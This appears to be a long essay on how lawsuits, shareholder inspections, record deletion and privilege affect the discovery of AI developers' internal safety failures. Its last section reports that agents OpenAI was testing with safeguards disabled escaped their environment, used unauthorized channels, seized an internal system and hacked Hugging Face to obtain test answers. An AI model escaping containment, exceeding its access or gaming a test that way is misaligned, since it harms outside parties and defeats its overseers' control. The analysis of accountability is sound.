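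A shareholder can therefore start an inspection with very little evidence but need much more to see an email. In the *Dayforce* case, decided in August 2026, a payroll software company had announced a $12.3 billion takeover in August 2025, and news articles soon quoted its chief executive as saying, "I'm going nowhere." The next month the company told shareholders that its executives had not discussed keeping their jobs with the buyer before signing. Mitchell, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, found a credible basis to investigate but refused to order informal messages about the chief executive's future. Mitchell thought the minutes, presentations and public statements were enough for the investigation, though they might not settle when executives discussed their jobs with the buyer.

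Shareholders have obtained more records in less typical cases. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025) granted a former chief executive nearly all the records requested, but only because the company failed to defend itself and the court took the allegations as true. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (Delaware Litigation, 2026) describes another case, in which a magistrate ordered some additional documents for a shareholder who wanted to value an investment. Neither decision is much help to someone investigating a safety failure at a company with good lawyers.

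The new limits look likely to last. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of SB 21 in February 2026 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026), and Wright notes that the challengers had not contested the changes to inspection rights.

If the Boeing case began today, shareholders could still get the minutes and agendas, which would show how little time the board had spent on safety. They would probably not get Collins's emails, which were Zurn's most direct evidence of what directors knew. The claim might have survived without them, because *Marchand* allows a court to infer bad faith when a board has no reporting system at all. Shareholders would find it harder to prove that directors with a reporting system had deliberately ignored a warning.

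The change excludes most of what a shareholder would want to see about internal AI use. The access log and the engineering manager's messages in the February example are outside all nine categories. Even a safety report that reached the directors might be excluded, because the law covers materials provided "in connection with actions taken" by the board, and a company could argue that a report the directors merely read doesn't qualify. Shareholders can ask for all of this in ordinary discovery, but only after their oversight claim has survived a motion to dismiss without it.

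### When a published safety claim is false

Investors can also sue for securities fraud if a company's statements about safety contradict what it does internally. Under federal law, they must usually show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important. They must also show that they relied on the statement when buying or selling shares and lost money when the truth came out.

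A developer's safety framework gives shareholders specific claims to test. "Safety is our highest priority" is usually too vague to sue over, but "No model receives write access before we complete a sabotage assessment" is a factual claim that one access log could disprove. Suppose a publicly traded developer repeated that claim in March, when its new model already had write access and the assessment was incomplete. People who bought shares that month could sue if the price fell when the breach became public. A company can reduce this risk by following its framework or by making the framework vaguer.

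The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investor fraud, accused SolarWinds of publishing a security statement that did not match its actual practices. The company's security chief had prepared internal presentations describing the weaknesses in its security. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the fraud claims based on that statement to proceed, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no trial decided whether the company had committed fraud.

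Unlike investors, the SEC can demand documents before filing a complaint. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to sue by requiring their complaint to identify each misleading statement and set out facts that strongly suggest the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. The Act also normally stops discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending. A judge can allow specific requests during that time, but only to preserve evidence or prevent undue harm to one side.

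Congress wanted to stop lawyers from filing weak suits and using the cost of discovery to extract settlements. That was a real problem, but the rule also protects companies whose misconduct is well hidden. An investor needs evidence from inside the company before the company has to hand any over, so investors rely on former employees, news reports, government investigations and documents from other lawsuits. For the February breach, they would probably need one of the few people who knew about it to talk.

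### Public benefit corporations and the stock market

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against a public benefit named in the company's charter. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce this duty, so the public cannot use it to sue a reckless company.

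Small shareholders can't enforce it either. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, so plaintiffs would have needed $10 billion of stock at that price. Investors with stakes that large are often the company's business partners. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company reorganized that month, and Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025. Such partners have better ways than a lawsuit to get information, and little reason to damage a company they depend on.

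An oversight claim is easier to bring because it enforces the ordinary duty of loyalty rather than the balancing duty. The 2 percent minimum should not apply to it, and it doesn't apply to a books-and-records demand. A privately held company can face either one, as Blue Bell did. The plaintiff in an oversight claim must have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrongdoing and must normally keep them throughout the case.

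Employees may be the most useful shareholders here, since many own stock and some know what to ask for, but companies sometimes make them sign away their inspection rights. In a recent Delaware case, published by LAW.co, the court found that a waiver in an employee's option agreement did not block a demand, though it still limited which records the employee could see. Employees who hold only unexercised options are not yet shareholders, and former employees who sell their stock lose the right to inspect. In *Ma v. iShopShops, Inc* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected a demand from someone who had stopped being a shareholder before filing suit.

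At the end of 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares, though the press reported that both were preparing to. A listing makes several of these suits easier. Plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock to enforce the balancing duty, if that is less than 2 percent of the company. Anyone who buys a share can make a books-and-records demand. The company must also report regularly on its business and risks, which gives investors more statements to compare with its conduct.

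Public and private companies differ most in securities fraud. The main federal fraud rule covers private share sales too, so Frantz Ward goes too far in writing that securities exposure "does not apply directly" to private companies. But private investors usually lack a practical way to sue as a group. In an efficient public market, a court can presume that everyone who bought at the market price relied on the company's public statements. Without that presumption, each investor has to prove reliance separately. A company going public also faces near-automatic liability for important false statements in its registration document, even if it did not know they were false. A developer that describes its internal safety practices there would have good reason to check first that the description is accurate.

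### What Musk's quarrel with OpenAI exposed

The most revealing records to come out of OpenAI came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, not from a shareholder demand. Musk, who helped found the company and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a promise to run it as a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit structure and wanted to control it.

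Discovery revealed what the company's leaders had written in private. In an October 2025 deposition, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he wrote for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, before they briefly removed Altman. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. An outside law firm later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required removal. In January 2026 the court unsealed private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried about whether it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. That month Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided that a jury should hear the case.

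These records became public before any trial, so Musk did not have to win the case to expose them. But few plaintiffs could have done the same. Musk had been present for the events in dispute, could afford years of litigation and was building a competing AI company. The documents also mostly concern money, control and the company's structure, because the lawsuit was about those subjects. A similar lawsuit would reveal a violation of an internal-use rule only if the rule was relevant to the dispute or someone had mentioned the violation in the same messages.

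A company can't easily predict such a dispute, so it has some reason to be careful about what its leaders do and write. But obeying its safety framework doesn't reduce the risk much, because a founder or former executive may sue over something unrelated to it.

### Better governance, paid for by insurers

Even if few shareholders win, the possibility of discovery may improve how companies behave. Gorga and Halberstam (2014), in *Litigation Discovery and Corporate Governance*, argue that scholars had overlooked discovery's influence on American companies. In 1938, new federal rules gave plaintiffs broad access to defendants' files, and judges and regulators have since repeatedly learned from lawsuits how companies work inside. Judges used that information to define directors' duties, and regulators used it to write new rules. Companies that expected similar requests adopted more careful decision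 procedures, kept better records and monitored themselves more closely.

Gorga and Halberstam describe discovery as disclosure after the fact, which makes the disclosures required in advance more reliable. A company is less likely to publish a false statement if a court may later compare it with internal files. They warn other countries against copying American disclosure rules without an equivalent way to investigate companies. SB 53 relies on the same combination of published promises and later lawsuits.

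Their account of the mechanism is persuasive, and Boeing's new safety committees fit it well. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in governance came from discovery, because stock exchanges, regulators and large investors were demanding many of the same changes. Better procedures don't guarantee safer products, as the door panel failure showed. SB 21 has since weakened the inspection right that gave Delaware shareholders some of this information before they sued.

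The main objection is that directors rarely pay. In 2006, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only about a dozen cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Delaware law generally doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for a settlement in a derivative suit, but it does let the company buy insurance that covers the settlement. These policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final court ruling has established it. Directors who settle before such a ruling keep their coverage, so they have a strong reason to avoid a trial.

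Insurance weakens the financial threat but doesn't remove it, because insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Still, a premium is a small cost for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Directors may care more about their reputations, and insurance could not have kept Boeing's "optional" call out of Zurn's opinion. If a director of an AI developer ignores a broken safety rule, the most likely personal consequence is that a judge will later describe it in an opinion. That can happen only if the warning reached the board and someone recorded it.

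## What if the firm writes nothing down, deletes it or routes it through lawyers?

Plaintiffs, investigators and shareholders can obtain only records that exist and that the company has no right to withhold. A company that expects trouble can delete records before anyone asks for them, send sensitive work through its lawyers and claim privilege, or avoid studying a risk or writing about it. Courts can punish improper deletion and override some claims of privilege, but they can do very little if the company never created a record.

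### When deletion becomes unlawful

American companies have no general duty to keep records in case somebody sues them. Specific laws require them to keep payroll, tax and similar files, but they can usually delete everything else on whatever schedule they like. The US Supreme Court said in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that policies setting such schedules are common and ordinarily lawful, even though companies adopt them partly to keep information from others, including the government.

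A company's freedom to delete records ends when it reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation, because it then has a duty to preserve evidence. It must suspend routine deletion and send staff a "litigation hold," an instruction to keep anything relevant. A formal demand, such as the one state attorneys general have sent OpenAI, removes any doubt that the duty has begun. A serious accident will often trigger the duty before anyone has complained.

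In the February example, the duty would probably begin in May, when the model damaged another company's systems. A developer that keeps its logs for only 30 days would already have deleted the decisive entry. The deletion would have been lawful because no one had been hurt or expected a lawsuit at the time. A short retention period set years in advance protects a company much better than destroying records after the duty begins, and it carries almost no legal risk.

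Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic records lost after the duty to preserve them begins. A judge can act only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the record and nothing else can replace it. If the loss hurt the other side's case, the judge can order measures no stronger than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the plaintiff tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and even gross carelessness doesn't meet that standard. These sanctions include telling jurors that they may, or must, presume the lost record was unfavorable to the company (an "adverse inference") and deciding the whole case against the company.

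An adverse inference is a weak deterrent because at best it puts the plaintiff back where the record would have put them. To use invented numbers, suppose a company facing a $5 billion claim has a 70 percent chance of losing if it hands over its log, so it expects to pay $3.5 billion. Suppose also that if it deletes the log, there is a 30 percent chance that the judge finds intent and gives an instruction as damaging as the log, and that otherwise the plaintiff loses. Deletion then lowers the company's expected payment by almost $2.5 billion, to $1.05 billion (30 percent of $3.5 billion).

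Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun. An engineer asked to delete records has little reason to take that risk for an employer. But prosecutors must prove intent, and leaving an automatic deletion setting unchanged looks much like an oversight.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched "history" on, in which case the company generally kept them for 30 days to 18 months. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. In a 2023 motion, the department said that Google had left this choice to employees and kept deleting "history off" chats every day until February 8, 2023. It also said Google knew that employees used these chats to discuss sensitive topics.

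Three federal judges considered the practice in separate antitrust cases, and Google lost all three.

| Case | Who decided the facts | What the judge did about the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, on the Android app store (2023) | A jury, with Judge James Donato presiding | Found that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of evidence, and told jurors they could infer that the chats were unfavorable |
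| US government, on search (2024) | Judge Amit Mehta | Criticized Google but imposed no sanction |
| US government, on advertising technology (2025) | Judge Leonie Brinkema | Called the conduct possibly sanctionable but imposed no sanction |

Google's defense in the Epic case had some merit. According to *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, the company argued that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rule "does not call for perfection," and that its opponents could not explain what the chats would add to a huge collection of emails, contracts and strategy documents. Donato was not persuaded, noting that Google had let each person who received a hold notice decide what to preserve. He also made Google pay the other side's costs of raising the issue. McKeown (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, upheld the jury's verdict on appeal, though nobody can tell how much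 the instruction about the chats influenced the jurors.

Mehta and Brinkema also disapproved of Google's conduct, as Donato had. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) reports that Mehta spent three pages of a 286-page ruling on it. He wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence," as quoted in Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. But both judges were deciding the facts themselves, and both had already found enough evidence against Google. Brinkema thought sanctions unnecessary for that reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*.

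That is a sensible way to settle one dispute but a poor way to discourage deletion. A company that loses on strong surviving evidence pays nothing extra for what it destroyed. An adverse inference could decide a case where the surviving evidence is weak, but the plaintiff may have given up long before asking for one. Google lost largely because so many other documents existed. In the February example, there may be only one log entry and a few messages.

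The litigation eventually led Google to change its chat policy in 2023 to preserve more messages, and the company is still paying legal fees over the dispute. In May 2025, advertisers and publishers asked another judge for an adverse inference over the same chats. Google replied that they had not shown it hid anything among the "mountains" of material it had produced (Sawicki, 2025, *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats*).

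### The accusations against OpenAI

In July 2026 the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other publishers asked a federal court in Manhattan to sanction OpenAI in their copyright suit. They accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT conversations it should have kept and of hiding tools that could have searched the rest (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The *Times* sued in December 2023 and wrote to OpenAI the next month asking it to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. The publishers say OpenAI then destroyed billions of conversations, including those users had deleted or chosen not to save. They say it also made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them, on at least 24 occasions. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to the allegations in the motion, deletion continued anyway, and OpenAI had to replace more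 than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because they no longer existed.

The accusation about search tools would matter more in a case about internal use. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no efficient way to search its training data. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no way to search a large set of conversations for specific content, and that building one would be expensive. The publishers say that OpenAI had already run such searches in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and had a collection of 78 million conversations with users' identities removed. They say they confirmed this only in April 2026, when Monaco testified for a second time. Wang had ordered the second session because Monaco was poorly prepared for the first, and it took place six weeks after the deadline for gathering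 evidence.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their articles. They also want OpenAI to pay part of their legal costs and the jury to hear about the deletions.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the *Times* of trying to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its August court response, the company said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest document productions in American history. It also described its conduct as routine in a hard-fought case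 (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

OpenAI has a reasonable defense for some of the early deletions, since many users had asked it to delete their conversations and the court declined in January 2025 to order wholesale preservation, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. That defense doesn't apply to deletions after the May order or to inaccurate statements about search tools, if the publishers can prove either. The public version of their motion redacts most of Monaco's key testimony, so outsiders can't yet judge how directly he contradicted the company.

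In March 2026, Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions while ordering OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). After the July motion, she told the two sides to agree on a schedule for further arguments (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by November. The court was then preparing to consider whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

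Whatever Wang decides, the publishers needed at least 14 motions and 11 hearings to get this far. The *Times* alone has spent more than $28 million on its suits against AI companies. A business that lost $3 million when a model damaged its servers could not justify spending that much, so it would have to accept the developer's account of which records the developer could search.

### What lawyers can keep secret

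Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. The usual justification is that people who fear disclosure won't tell their lawyers the truth, and lawyers need the truth to help them obey the law. For example, privilege makes it easier for an engineering manager to ask the company's lawyer whether early write access breaks the safety framework, a question that should get an honest answer.

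But privilege protects the communication and not the facts in it, a distinction the US Supreme Court made in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The manager can refuse to say what they told the lawyer but must still tell a plaintiff who asks when the model got write access. Attaching the access log to an email to the lawyer doesn't make the log privileged. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion doesn't make the discussion privileged either, because the communication has to be mainly about getting legal advice.

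Companies often act as if copying in a lawyer made a message privileged. Computer Weekly reported that Google trained employees to add in-house lawyers to written messages on some sensitive subjects. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged just to show they were confidential, according to *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. A judge who inspects a falsely labeled document will reject the label. But the other side sees only a brief description of each withheld document, so it may not challenge the label, and the document then stays withheld.

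A separate rule, work-product protection, covers material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. It could matter a great deal after an AI accident, when a company's lawyers would probably commission the technical investigation. But courts may deny the protection if the company would have produced much the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers oversaw a forensic report by the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, partly because Mandiant already had a contract for this kind of work. A developer whose framework requires it to investigate safety incidents would face the same difficulty.

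Clients also lose privilege if they use a lawyer's services to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. This exception finally exposed the tobacco industry's research.

### The tobacco industry's lawyers

In 1954 American cigarette companies publicly promised to support independent research into smoking and health. Their lawyers helped choose "special projects" likely to produce useful evidence or friendly witnesses for trials, and companies claimed that the results were privileged because lawyers had been involved. In a 1985 memo, J. Kendrick Wells, an in-house lawyer at Brown & Williamson, proposed removing biological research from the company's files as "deadwood." He added that staff should not make notes or lists of what they removed.

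This worked for a long time. Smokers had been suing the tobacco industry for 40 years without collecting any damages when Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued it in August 1994. The Minnesota plaintiffs demanded far more internal files than any individual smoker could have afforded to pursue. The companies eventually produced more than 30 million pages and claimed privilege over roughly 200,000 further documents.

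Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick could not read all of those, so he had a court-appointed official sort them into categories and examine samples. In March 1998 he ordered the companies to release about 39,000 of them, relying on the crime-fraud exception. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused to step in that April, and a congressional committee soon put the documents on the internet. In May, as the jury was about to deliberate, the industry agreed to pay Minnesota more than $6 billion over 25 years and to open its files to the public.

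The industry's use of lawyers to shield its documents eventually failed completely, but only after a state government and a large insurer challenged it, and by then it had given the industry decades of sales. Most of the people who made the decisions in the 1950s and 1960s had retired or died. That could encourage an AI developer's executives to use the same tactic, if they expected a dispute over privilege to outlast their careers.

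Courts might also reach a result faster today, because they now search electronic files by keyword and with software, and judges know what happened in the tobacco litigation. But the volume of documents has grown too. If a company's AI tools produced millions of pages a week and automatically labeled a tenth of them privileged, a judge would again have to rely on samples.

### When employees ask an AI model instead

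Employees increasingly ask a chatbot before they ask a lawyer. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged. The defendant, a Texas finance executive accused of a $150 million fraud, had used Claude to prepare documents after learning that he was a target of the investigation, and later sent them to his lawyers. According to *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026), prosecutors argued that Claude is not a lawyer and that sending an existing document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. They also argued that work-product protection generally requires a lawyer's direction and that using an outside company's platform undermines confidentiality. Rakoff agreed that the documents were not protected, partly because users accept under Anthropic's privacy policy that their inputs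 are not confidential.

The confidentiality point would be weaker inside an AI developer, because employees use the company's own model on its own machines. The other arguments would still apply. If the engineering manager in February asked the model, "Can I give the new version write access before the sabotage assessment is done?", the question would be an ordinary business record. It would also be better evidence than almost anything else in the file, because it would show that the manager knew about the rule. Its legal status might be different if a company lawyer had told the manager to use the model to help prepare legal advice.

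Courts have not settled whether exchanges with a chatbot can be withheld. A magistrate judge in Michigan ruled the same month that a woman representing herself could withhold her exchanges with ChatGPT as work product, reasoning that the chatbot was a tool and not another person. Work product protection covers material prepared for litigation, so the ruling does not extend to an engineer's routine use of AI.

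AI tools make it harder to write nothing down. Engineers who once settled a question in conversation may now ask a coding agent, which records the exchange, the commands it ran and the files it changed. Cox and Dabdoub advise companies to treat prompts, outputs and logs as a source of evidence and include them in litigation holds. But the software can also delete these records automatically, and the company that writes it can set a 30-day limit before it has anything to hide.

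Another ruling would make it risky for a developer to reveal only its favorable tests. In music publishers' suit against Anthropic, a California federal judge decided in December 2025 that a party using its own tests of an AI model as evidence must also hand over the unsuccessful prompts. The publishers had run those tests, but by the same reasoning, a developer that showed a jury reassuring results to prove its model safe would have to produce the unfavorable ones too.

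### Does discovery punish companies for looking?

A company can avoid all these disputes by not investigating the risk. Philip Morris nearly did this in 1984, when it closed a laboratory where Victor DeNoble had shown that rats would repeatedly press a lever for nicotine. Employees can also avoid creating records without an order from management. Anton Valukas, who investigated GM's ignition switch, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

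Executives sometimes present this as a reason to leave their research alone. In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), argued that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to study them. Meta is a good test of that argument because its research, its attempts to limit the research and the legal consequences are now partly public.

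The *Wall Street Journal* had just published internal research that former employee Frances Haugen took from the company. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues and that some of the studies were small. It added that on 11 of 12 subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These are fair criticisms of how people read the slide, but a third of an already vulnerable group is still many teenagers.

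By then, Facebook had already ended a better study. Project Mercury, which it ran with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who left Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The company stopped the work and told staff that media coverage had tainted the result. One employee compared keeping the findings quiet to the tobacco industry's behavior. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Participants who know they are being studied may indeed report what they expect to feel, though a flawed method is usually a reason to run a better study.

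After Haugen's leak, Meta restricted access to sensitive research. In 2025 current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception, so Meta could not keep that advice secret.

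Two juries that had seen internal documents ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million, about 0.2 percent of its 2025 revenue, for misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman who had used their services since childhood. Meta's share was $4.2 million. The company said it would appeal both verdicts.

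Zuckerberg's argument is partly right. Meta's research became evidence against it, and Meta responded by controlling research more tightly. A competitor that had never asked teenagers how they felt would have had fewer damaging documents. However, the immediate cause of the tighter control was a leak to the press, and fear of bad publicity alone might have led a company to do the same. Ending a study also created evidence, because staff discussed the decision in writing.

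Ignorance protects a company less than the argument suggests. A developer that never tests its models for sabotage can still be negligent, because a plaintiff can claim that a reasonable company would have run the test. Ignorance helps more against punitive damages, which generally depend on what the company knew. A company willing to act on bad results benefits from testing, because it prevents some accidents and can better defend itself against claims over the rest. Internal research creates the most legal risk for a company that finds a serious problem and does nothing about it.

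Honest companies face a problem with false alarms. If a safety team runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Years later, after an unrelated accident, a plaintiff's lawyer could show the jury that one result. The team could reduce the problem by recording why it dismissed the result, but a nervous manager may prefer to run fewer tests.

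### Compulsory records or a legal shield

Lawmakers could respond to lawful deletion by requiring developers to keep certain records whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. American financial regulators already require brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. In September 2022, the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a total of $1.1 billion because employees had discussed business in personal text messages that the firms did not preserve. The SEC did not have to prove that the missing messages concealed anything or that an investor had lost money.

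SB 53 contains only a weak version of such a rule. A company that redacts its published safety documents must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law doesn't require it to keep the access logs or messages that would show whether it followed those documents.

A short, useful rule for internal AI use could require developers to record which version of a model was running, every change to its permissions, and when staff started and finished each required assessment. Developers would keep these records for at least three years, the time California usually allows for suing over property damage. The records would be much smaller than full logs of an agent's activity and reveal little about employees' private lives. Full logs cost more to store and would be more valuable to an attacker, so a shorter retention period might make sense for them.

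Record-keeping rules can't make people write down why they made a decision, and a company might break them as quietly as it breaks its safety framework. In the earlier worked example, the February breach was still profitable even when the decisive record was almost certain to survive. Congress or the courts would also have to make the rules enforceable in lawsuits, because under the official notes to Rule 37(e), a company that had to keep a record for some other reason did not necessarily have a duty to keep it for the plaintiff. A statute could close that gap in state courts by letting jurors presume that any missing required record would have hurt the company's case.

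A legal privilege would address a firm's fear that investigating itself will create evidence for a lawsuit. Some American courts have recognized one for "self-critical analysis," which keeps a company's candid review of its own failings out of a lawsuit. It began with a 1970 case about hospital staff reviewing patients' deaths, but most courts have since been unwilling to extend it. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to a cruise company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good reasons to prevent accidents anyway and that no one had shown that disclosure discourages such reviews.

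Congress has given hospitals more protection. A 2005 law lets them send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organizations without those analyses becoming evidence in most lawsuits. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still use it to prove what happened.

The same division would suit AI developers. In the February example, a shield could cover a frank review of why the assessment was late and how to prevent a repeat, provided the company sent the review to a regulator. It would not cover the access log, the assessment or the messages in which the manager chose to go ahead. A broader shield would be a mistake, because Meta could have claimed it for Project Mercury and the tobacco companies could have claimed it for 40 years of biological research. Rules requiring companies to keep records should also come before any shield. The evidence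 that discovery discourages safety research comes from a few companies that had other reasons to keep quiet, whereas a 30-day deletion setting would certainly have erased the February log.

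## What has happened so far when AI in internal use harmed outsiders?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the intrusion. This case is much closer to the February example than cases involving cars or chemicals are, and it gives an early look at how well lawsuits and investigations work when internal AI use harms an outsider.

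OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. For the test, it turned off the software that normally stops them from carrying out dangerous attacks. According to OpenAI, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

### Who noticed first, and when OpenAI knew

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, and it did so and stopped the agent in mid-July. It announced the incident on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that it did not yet know which model was responsible. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

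OpenAI had received warnings from its own systems well before that. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they advise that it doesn't need to stop |
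| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A third alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its agents again |
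| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

When OpenAI made the connection, a week after the attack ended, it had already known for more than three weeks that agents in its hacking tests were doing things they shouldn't. Another team had noticed the unauthorized messages in May, but the people who handled the July 5 incident did not know about them or did not see why they mattered. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Its staff followed up their alerts but underestimated what they found, whereas Uber's managers had rarely watched the videos that would have shown them a problem.

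In its first public statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." That is true of the July 19 alert, which concerned OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI and Hugging Face together confirmed the link to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, by comparing stolen credentials. A reader of the statement could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack by itself. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing.

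### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the most important facts in its July 21 statement. It said the two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. It also said that both had been running with weaker safeguards and had taken test answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. It did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July.

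Pressure for more detail grew quickly. At a press event two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, the company promised to publish a technical report. Fortune also reported that Hugging Face then released a 23-page account of the attack, and that OpenAI published a much shorter update alongside it. OpenAI disclosed there that the agents had used four accounts at four other online services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests.

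The full report came out on August 26. OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the incident a "warning shot." METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a separate investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

OpenAI was much more open than Cruise, which took a month to tell federal regulators in writing that its car had dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection and later published embarrassing facts that no outsider could have found, such as the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. But OpenAI already knew on July 20 that Hugging Face had evidence pointing to it, so the quick announcement is weak evidence of what a developer would do if its victim had no idea who was responsible.

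More incidents came to light after July. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and incidents involving Australian government websites. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian health department's site.

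Walker and Lotz also describe a September 26 Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. Only dozens had been publicly known. Most of the cases examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. In July, OpenAI had said that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, but anyone relying on that statement would have badly underestimated how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved.

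### Did OpenAI break an internal-use rule?

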